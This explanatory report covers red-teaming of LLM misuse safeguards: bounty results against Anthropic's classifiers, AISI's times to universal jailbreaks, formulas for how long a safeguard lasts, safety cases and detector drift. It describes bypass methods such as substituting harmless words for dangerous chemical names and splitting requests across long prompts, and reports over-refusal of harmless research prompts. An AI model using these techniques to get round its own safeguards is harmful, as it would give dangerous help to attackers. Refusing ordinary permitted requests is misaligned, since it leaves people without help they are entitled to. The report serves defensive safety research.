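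For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part over two months. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but no single jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

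But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot. It also needed a lot of computing power because its classifiers were built from the same model they guarded. The test therefore showed that a very strict classifier could resist skilled attackers for months, but it didn't show whether a classifier practical enough for a commercial product could do the same.

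Anthropic then built an updated version of the classifiers from a smaller model and trained it on many more examples of harmless requests. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The jailbreaks included techniques absent from the training data, but the set was fixed, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers hold up against attackers who adapt.

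In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

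Two conditions made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a person making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

Several of the successful methods disguised the answer, for instance by replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Further testing found that this was a general weakness, because the output classifier never received the prompt. Attackers could also scatter the pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking prompt and have the model put them together. These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with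 one method and 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the difference between the two methods, because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weakened the model less.

The 2026 redesign therefore judges the prompt and the answer together. In its final form, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss fewer attacks than either does alone.

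Anthropic paid people to attack each stage of the redesign. The table shows the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per million queries | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
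| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the original design were universal, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

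The reduction in extra computing is large and well supported. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the original design refused only 0.073% of live traffic in the 2026 tests, which makes the drop about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

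There is little evidence that the final version is harder to break than the intermediate ones. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage version, testers would find between one and two high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, and they found one. Anthropic also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds.

A bounty programme can miss weaknesses that a well-equipped attacker would find. The paid testers found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers used 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as people sent to the final version.

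### Whether the strongest attacker is the right one to test

Some of these tests assume attackers with far more resources than most real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues set no firm limit on computing power, and say they wanted to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A critic could reply that difficulty is what matters in practice. Few people who misuse a chatbot have a cluster of specialised processors, a team of researchers or the model's weights. A safeguard that takes an expert several days to defeat would stop nearly everyone else, and the operator may notice the attempt. On this view, a 95% success rate for an attacker with unlimited resources is a poor measure of how much harm a safeguard prevents.

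The objection is unconvincing because people who face the same safeguard can copy one another's jailbreaks. The ability of the average attacker therefore matters much less than that of the best attacker who is willing to share. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary rented processors is not secure in the way good encryption is, since breaking good encryption would take more computing than anyone has.

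This reply is strongest for universal jailbreaks that people can copy as text. It is weaker when an attack needs new expert work for each request, or when the company blocks the attack before it spreads. It is weaker still for attacks that require the model's internal values, such as the one on LADE, because outsiders can get these values from an open-weight model but not from a hosted one.

Tests of a widely used safeguard should include the strongest attacker available and also record how the success rate grows with effort. The strongest attacker is needed to show whether a serious weakness exists, because a test with little effort may miss the one jailbreak that everyone will later use. The growth in success indicates how many people could find the weakness and how soon, whereas a single success rate at unlimited effort does not show how long the safeguard delays attackers.

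### Common testing errors

Old attack lists make safeguards look better than they are. Developers often train on the same public jailbreaks they later test against, and according to Nasr and colleagues, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. Attacks also tend to work less well on systems other than the one they were written for. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks and found that they worked again in 67% of trials on the original model but in only 12% on other models. A low success rate for borrowed attacks may therefore mean only that they were written for a different target.

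Weak attackers have the same effect. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, the success rate varied by 23 percentage points between attack programs, although all of them used the same underlying model. The result of running one program with its default settings therefore depends as much on that program as on the safeguard. Three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests.

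A faulty grader can make a safeguard look weaker or stronger than it is. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, the best-scoring participants mostly exploited the automated grader. They reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the terms the grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading was weaker than the classifiers. In the public demonstration, the grader sometimes refused to grade submissions, including 10% of those for one question.

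Judges also disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues had three other automated judges grade 467 responses, and they agreed with the original judge on 85–91% of them. The disagreements largely cancelled out, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer under LADE stayed between about 2% and 3% whichever judge was used. Testers can't count on disagreements cancelling out, especially when comparing two safeguards whose success rates differ by only one or two percentage points.

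Finally, testers sometimes examine the classifier but overlook the software around it. One participant in the prototype test appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, and a programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, so the final round should use the complete system, set up as customers will receive it.

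## Estimating how long a safeguard will hold

Operators have to decide whether to release a safeguard, how soon to retest it and how quickly they must repair it if it fails. They usually start by estimating its time to break, which is the effort an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, normally measured in expert hours.

Time to break is measured in hours of attackers' work, but an operator needs to know how many days a safeguard will last. A safeguard that takes 500 hours to break could last most of a year against one hobbyist and less than three days against a hundred. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but it depends on assumptions that are often wrong.

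### Measured times

The most complete public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its red team measures how long it takes to find a single attack that reliably draws out forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

| Comparison | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
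| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

AISI's much-quoted 40-fold improvement comes from the first row. Part of the gap arises because a published attack still worked on the older system, while the testers had to invent their own for the newer one.

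AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to get past a safeguard. Davies, who leads the red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". It also doesn't measure whether an answer would help anyone. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or too technical for a novice.

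AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It attributes the wide spread in the table mainly to how much work each company put into its defences and where it directed that work. Some monitors cover only biology. Biology is also easier to restrict because fewer people have harmless reasons to ask about its most dangerous topics.

More capable models are not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to talk to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot follow.

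These figures date from 2025. AISI's website listed no second edition of the trends report by late October 2026, so newer evidence comes from scattered sources. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 later said that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss in the model's ability. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

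The times of seven hours, six hours and "within hours" don't establish a trend, because the tests differed. The earlier result concerned biology and the later ones cybersecurity, where legitimate work looks much more like misuse. AISI's testers also had unusual help with GPT-5.6, since they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and they received the classifiers' verdicts as they worked.

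OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like Astra, its next model, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Four private red-teaming organisations found none that met its criteria. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows how long the safeguards would take to break, because OpenAI's description of the private testing doesn't include the hours spent, and a refusal rate doesn't measure effort. A more useful test gives adaptive attackers a budget of n attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Plotting the pass rate against n shows how resistance falls as effort grows.

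### From attacker hours to calendar days

Suppose attackers find λ universal jailbreaks per hour of work, N people are attacking, and each works h hours a day. Together they work Nh hours a day and find λNh jailbreaks a day on average, so the expected wait for the first is:

expected wait = 1 / (λNh) days

If attackers find one break per 500 hours of work, the break rate λ is 0.002 per hour. A hundred people working two hours each put in 200 hours a day, which gives an average of 0.4 breaks a day and an expected wait of 2.5 days for the first break.

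The actual wait could be much shorter or longer. If every hour of work has the same small chance of success, the probability that the safeguard remains unbroken after t days is e^(−λNht). In this example, the safeguard has a 33% chance of being broken on the first day and a 6% chance of lasting a week.

The table gives expected waits when each attacker works two hours a day.

| Hours of effort per break | 10 attackers | 100 attackers | 1,000 attackers |
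|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 500 | 25 days | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| 5,000 | 250 days | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| 50,000 | 6.8 years | 250 days | 25 days |

If a safeguard takes ten times as long to break but ten times as many people attack it, it lasts no longer than before. Operators rarely know how many attackers they have, but Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 gives some idea of how much effort a well-publicised target attracts. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in a week, or about 530 hours a day. At that pace, a safeguard that takes 500 hours to break would last about a day.

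### What zero breaks proves

Testers sometimes find no universal jailbreak at all, as in Anthropic's 1,700-hour test of its latest classifiers. That result does not mean the break rate is zero. If the true rate is λ, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

For 1,700 hours of testing, the upper bound on the break rate is 3/1,700, or one break per 567 hours. At that rate, a safeguard would be broken an average of 176 times in 100,000 hours of public effort, which is about six months at the pace of Anthropic's demonstration. It would last 2.8 days on average if a hundred people worked on breaking it for two hours a day each. The test cannot rule out a rate this high at the 95% level, though the true rate may be far lower.

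A forecast, unlike an upper bound, requires an assumption about which break rates were plausible before the test. If every rate was equally plausible, a safeguard that has survived T hours of testing has a T/(T + M) chance of surviving another M hours. With T = 1,700 and M = 100,000, that chance is 1.7%. A common alternative assumption, which gives more weight to low rates, raises it to about 13%, so at least one break is very likely under either assumption.

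Longer tests help, but no affordable test can show that a strong safeguard will hold for long against the public. Suppose attackers spend 200 hours a day on a safeguard. To show with 95% confidence that it will last at least 30 days on average, testers would need to attack it for 18,000 hours without breaking it. To show with the same confidence that it has a 95% chance of surviving 100,000 attacker hours, they would need about 5.8 million hours, or roughly 2,900 people working full time for a year. Testing can still expose a weak safeguard within days.

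The result also depends on what counts as a break. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours in Claude Fable 5's public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only for particular tasks. The upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is one per 333 hours. For task-specific jailbreaks, the best estimate is one per 500 hours and the upper bound is one per 159 hours.

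People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak even after a model is public. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. Testers should agree on a definition before they start, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick one that reduces the count from two breaks to zero.

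### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations so far treat all attackers as equally skilled, every hour as independent and the break rate as constant.

Unequal skill is the easiest problem to handle, because the formula still works if λ is an average over all attackers' hours. Suppose 1,000 people each attack for two hours a day. Ten are experts who need 500 hours per break, and the other 990 need 50,000. The expected wait is then 12.6 days, and the ten experts account for half of the breaks. The wait would be six hours if everyone were an expert and 25 days if no one were. An operator therefore needs to know roughly how many experts are attacking, which is harder to find out than the total number of attackers.

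Hours of automated search are even harder to compare with hours of human work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without one. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%, and OpenAI's repairs reduced that to zero. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, so OpenAI's huge search by one method had revealed little about what a different team would find.

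Attackers' hours are not independent either. People speed one another up when they share partial successes and waste effort when they repeat the same failed ideas. Some work also has to happen in sequence. In the table, 100 people break a seven-hour safeguard in 50 minutes. But if one person must spend all seven hours learning how the safeguard behaves, then at two hours a day the work takes until the fourth day, however many others are trying. Under the same assumption, the wait for a 500-hour safeguard grows from 2.5 days to 250. Real searches fall between these extremes, and closer to the shorter wait when attackers pool their notes.

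In Anthropic's demonstration, the four participants who got past every question all did so in the last two of its seven days, which is evidence against a constant success rate. If participants worked about equally each day, they spent roughly 2,640 hours in the first five days. An analyst who stopped there would have calculated an upper bound of one success per 880 hours. Over the next 1,060 hours, the actual rate was one per 265, more than three times the bound. Some delay was likely because participants had to get past several questions to finish, but attackers who learn as they go will produce the same pattern. A short test can therefore make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

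The rate also changes over months. A published technique or a new attack program can raise it suddenly, and a repair can lower it. Davies says whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. An estimate from before release therefore needs regular updates from new tests and from any decline the operator measures in real traffic.

Test conditions can make the estimate too short or too long. Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning will find jailbreaks sooner than outsiders, who also lose time whenever the company closes their accounts. But a few weeks of paid testing may not show what one unusually gifted attacker among millions of users could do. Operators should therefore estimate how long the safeguard will hold under different assumptions about attackers' skill and cooperation, and plan repairs around the shortest estimates.

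### How a safety case uses the estimates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the idea from a British military standard and describes two versions for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once the model has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

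*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety argument for an imaginary developer, who must show that its safeguards keep expected harm below a fixed threshold. The paper considers a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who wants to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has gotten the model to fulfill after each period of effort. Answers score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Instead of closing red-teamers' accounts during the test, the developer adds a time penalty whenever a ban would have applied. It estimates this penalty by having a separate team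 try to get around the identity checks.

The result is E(r), the total time an attacker spends getting past the safeguards to fulfil r requests. If a novice would make Q requests a day to an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same requests in the same order either way, so the chance of success, p, is the same but comes later:

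p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards prevent harm because some people give up before they succeed. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and subtracts the harm expected with no assistant.

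A simplified example with invented figures shows how the estimate works. Twenty novices make an attempt each year, and anyone who gets 60 useful answers has a 10% chance of success. At two requests a day, an unguarded model provides the answers in 30 days. If 40% of novices persist that long, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year. Suppose getting past the safeguards adds 90 days, and only 5% of novices persist for the full 120. The expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy, the extra delay almost disappears and the expected number returns to 0.8.

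The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing after release, because the red team's original estimate may not stay valid. The red team is allowed to look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets, as a novice might, so the evaluation can include what other attackers have discovered. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

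Clymer and colleagues tested whether responding within a month is soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's attempt takes weeks or months and most attempts were at an early stage when the jailbreak appeared. The developer could therefore lose the safeguard completely and still act in time. Both periods are illustrative, and a real developer might need more or less than a month.

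A one-month repair is plausible, since Anthropic trained a new classifier against one Fable 5 bypass within three weeks of the model's release. But the three-month limit starts when a jailbreak appears, and the month for repair starts only when the developer notices it. Shen and colleagues studied one family of jailbreaks that took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. A developer who learned of such a jailbreak only when it reached Reddit would already have missed the three-month limit.

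Developers may also fail to fix jailbreaks as fast as people find them. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that a developer can fix every jailbreak in a report and still face new ones within hours. The developer can then satisfy the safety case only by restricting access, which is the most expensive commitment in the plan and the one a company will be most reluctant to keep.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt the harm, which seems optimistic for a widely publicized jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days. They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious values can compensate for this uncertainty, but they may also cause repeated false alarms. Even so, a developer using the model must state how many attempts it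 expects, how long attackers persist and how fast it can respond, and outsiders can challenge each figure.

### What a temporary safeguard can buy

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be worth having if people use the time before it fails. In AISI's argument for an "adaptation buffer", building a model with any given ability becomes cheaper over time, so sooner or later someone will offer that ability without working safeguards. At first, though, only a few expensive models have it, and defending them well delays the point at which misuse becomes cheap and common.

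Clymer and colleagues' model also includes preparation, which lowers either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers have equally capable tools.

A safeguard delays attackers only until it breaks or a comparable model without one becomes available, whichever comes first. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A cyber safeguard that held for two years would therefore delay attackers by about half a year at most, because they could then switch to an open model. Competing hosted models can shorten the delay further. If one company's model takes five hours to break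 and a similar one takes 30 minutes, attackers will use the one that is easier to break.

Developers may have more time in biology if they can keep dangerous knowledge out of open models. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed harmful abilities effectively and selectively. But someone who wanted those abilities back might be able to restore them with further training.

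Safeguards meant to stop attackers from exploiting software flaws also hold back the defenders who fix them, unless those defenders get separate access. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to confirm that a software flaw was real, compared with 92% under OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI first gave this access to a limited set of organisations, so many defenders still had to wait.

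A safeguard delays misuse compared with releasing the same model without one, but releasing a safeguarded model may still lead to earlier misuse than not releasing it, because some attackers will get through. The delay is therefore a reason to add safeguards to a model that a company is going to release anyway, but it does not by itself justify the release.

A few months is also very little time for public institutions. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her up at night. The case for gaining time is strongest when defenders have a specific job they can finish in that time, such as repairing a known set of software flaws. It is much weaker when they need new laws or institutions that will take years to build.

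## Measuring decline after release

A safeguard's catch rate is the share of harmful inputs it stops. It can fall after release for three reasons. Drift happens when users change what they send without anyone trying to beat this safeguard, for example by copying jailbreaks that became popular on another chatbot. Adaptation happens when attackers study the safeguard and design inputs to get past it. The operator can also accidentally lower the catch rate by updating the model, retraining the classifier or moving the threshold.

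The operator needs to know which of these has happened because the repairs differ. A classifier needs newer training data if its traffic has changed since it was trained, but it may only need a new threshold after a bad update.

### Telling the causes apart

No single measurement separates drift, adaptation and the operator's own changes.

| Measurement | If traffic drifts | If attackers adapt | If the operator changes the system |
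|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a fixed set of attacks | Same result | Same result | Result can change |
| Fresh adaptive test with a fixed budget | Little effect | Testers who use the new methods succeed sooner | Result can change |
| Labelled sample of live traffic | Miss rate can change | Miss rate can change | Miss rate can change |

A replay reruns the same attacks, so a lasting change in the result must come from the system. With a labelled sample of live traffic, reviewers judge whether each prompt is harmful and compare their verdicts with the classifier's decisions. This shows a rise in misses but not its cause. If live misses rise while the replay result stays flat, the traffic has changed, and the operator still has to determine whether the cause is drift or attackers adapting.

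A fresh adaptive test helps with that decision. If testers using methods now circulating break the safeguard with much less effort than at release, attackers have probably learned something about it. The operator can also run the prompts that the safeguard missed through a comparable classifier that attackers have never faced. Ordinary drift should get past both classifiers about equally often, while attacks fitted to the deployed classifier should beat it more often than the other one. This check isn't conclusive, because some jailbreaks developed against one classifier also work on others.

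An operator who only reruns old attacks may wrongly conclude that a model has become harder to jailbreak. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023. A fixed set of handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 77.2% of the time on the March version, 66.1% on the June version and 51.3% on the November version. New attacks written for each version succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three.

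Replays also need controlled conditions. Many chatbots receive the current date in their hidden instructions, and *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing only this date made the success rate of one published jailbreak method vary between 58% and 93%. The replay set should include attacks that failed at release as well as those that worked. Some past successes were lucky, so a set of only successful attacks will tend to succeed less often when replayed, even if nothing has changed.

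### A detector left unchanged for nine months

*JailbreaksOverTime* provides the most detailed public measurement of drift. Privacy restrictions prevented the use of traffic from AI companies, so the paper instead uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from public sources, dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, the site where users voted on which ones worked. The researchers recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site, which contained 76 universal jailbreaks that fitted the study. The snapshots recorded votes but not how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers simulated use by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. The probability of picking a jailbreak was proportional to its net votes for novices, and to how fast its votes were rising for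 experienced users.

Another 900 or so came from the collection that Shen and colleagues gathered from forums and websites. The researchers found many of its labels unsuitable for training a detector. Removing duplicates left 2,674 prompts, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of these, mostly because the prompts were role-playing scenes or worked for only one request. They then attached a different harmful request to nearly every jailbreak in the dataset, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

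The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers read 1,200 that had drawn toxic answers from a test model and found 54 more jailbreaks among them.

They then trained a detector, built from a Llama model with three billion parameters, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, or from 20 to 550 misses per 10,000 jailbreaks.

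| Detector | False alarm rate | Missed over the whole test period | Missed in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Never retrained | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The size of the decline depends heavily on the threshold. An operator who accepted ten times as many false alarms would have had fewer than half as many misses in the last month. The counts are also small, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size. An average month contains about 390 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% is about 21 misses and 0.2% is less than one.

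The experiment measures drift, not adaptation to the detector. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. Nobody in 2023 could have done so, because the detector did not yet exist, and people wrote those jailbreaks to defeat the chatbots of the time. A detector that attackers can query and study could decline much faster.

More than three-quarters of the jailbreaks are simulated draws from 76 texts, and the simulation introduces each text only on the day its votes peaked. The measured speed of drift therefore depends partly on the researchers' model of how users choose jailbreaks. The data also exclude attacks spread over several messages. The result is good evidence that a detector left unchanged gets worse, but an operator in 2026 can't use it to predict how many months a detector will last.

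### Retraining and monitoring by effect

The researchers tried to keep the detector current without paying people to label new prompts. Each week, they used the existing detector to label that week's prompts, added them to the training data and trained a new detector. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as retraining on correct labels did. In the last month, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining at the same false alarm rate.

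This self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to label almost all of each week's prompts correctly. It also needed enough labelled data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a 0.1% false alarm rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained.

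Real traffic could be harder still, because jailbreaks may be much rarer there than in the dataset, where they make up about 17% of prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every jailbreak, and most of the prompts that the detector then learned to treat as jailbreaks would be harmless. The study did not test self-training under such conditions. Attackers may also interfere with self-training. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt a classifier that learns automatically from new attacks.

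The second remedy is to detect a jailbreak by its effect instead of its wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, a monitor separates the user's prompt into the harmful request and the text around it. It then puts ten other harmful requests, each from a different category, into the same surrounding text and sends them to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor labels the text a universal jailbreak.

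At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers and 18.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector missed 0.2% at the same rate. But the monitor did much better than the detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The researchers give no false alarm rate for this comparison, although the monitor's normal setting is 1%. They suggest using the monitor mainly to alert human analysts, who could then add examples of a new attack to the detector's training data.

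### Declines that the operator causes

Updates can weaken a safeguard even when its inputs stay the same. *Watch Your Language* (2023) used two versions of GPT-3.5, released in March and June 2023, to moderate the same Reddit comments with the same instructions. The median share of rule-breaking comments that the model missed rose from 37% to 60%. When the newer version flagged a comment, it was right more often (83% of the time, up from 75%), so the update in effect led to fewer false alarms but more misses.

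Over the same three months, OpenAI's models became harder to jailbreak. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) replayed one well-known jailbreak and found that GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks. Around an update to GPT-3.5 in February 2024, every attack became less effective except PAIR, which writes new prompts in response to the target's answers.

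Newer models don't consistently refuse more or less than older ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent the same 141 biology prompts to three versions of Claude Opus and found no meaningful difference between 4.5 and 4.6. Version 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless research prompts, up from 32.9%. The earlier versions already refused every prompt with potential for misuse, so an operator who tracked only those refusals would have missed this increase.

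Probes are especially sensitive to updates because they take their input from inside the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a related or newer public version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. After an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, the probe became too permissive, and its catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

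AUROC, a standard quality score, barely reflected this failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and in the Mistral case it fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but many no longer reach the threshold. Operators therefore need to measure misses and false alarms at the threshold they use.

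The repair can be simple. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. This brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study. They tested the case where an operator keeps an old probe on a new model. OpenAI avoids this by training new probes for every release. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that a smaller change, fine-tuning, also often made a model's probes unreliable, but storing the weights at lower precision mostly did not.

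Some apparent declines are differences between test and live performance that existed from the first day. According to *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a threshold set on a clean set of harmless prompts can produce a very different false alarm rate on real users' messages. Operators should take their baseline from live traffic soon after launch, not from pre-launch tests.

Businesses that rent a model may not know when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that detects changes by sending a model the single letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities of the first token in its reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year. Over more than four months, the researchers tracked 189 connections to hosted models and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. The test works only if the provider discloses these probabilities.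 It can't distinguish a weakened safeguard from new hardware, but customers can use it to decide when to run a replay.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked refusals directly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks from the summer of 2025, they asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from about 20% to 60%, with no announcement from OpenAI. The company's separate moderation filter stayed constant between public updates. Because the pages were harmless, the study measures false alarms but not the miss rate.

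To check how misleading a single replay can be, Dai and colleagues also resubmitted a page on anti-abortion movements that GPT-4.1 had not refused before. The model refused it in 75 of 100 new attempts. Operators therefore need to repeat prompts near the refusal boundary many times before concluding that anything has changed.

### Attacks missing from the operator's statistics

No public study from 2025 or 2026 reports the miss rate of a company's deployed misuse safeguard on its live traffic at successive dates. In October 2026, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* still cited *JailbreaksOverTime* as its evidence that detector performance declines over time.

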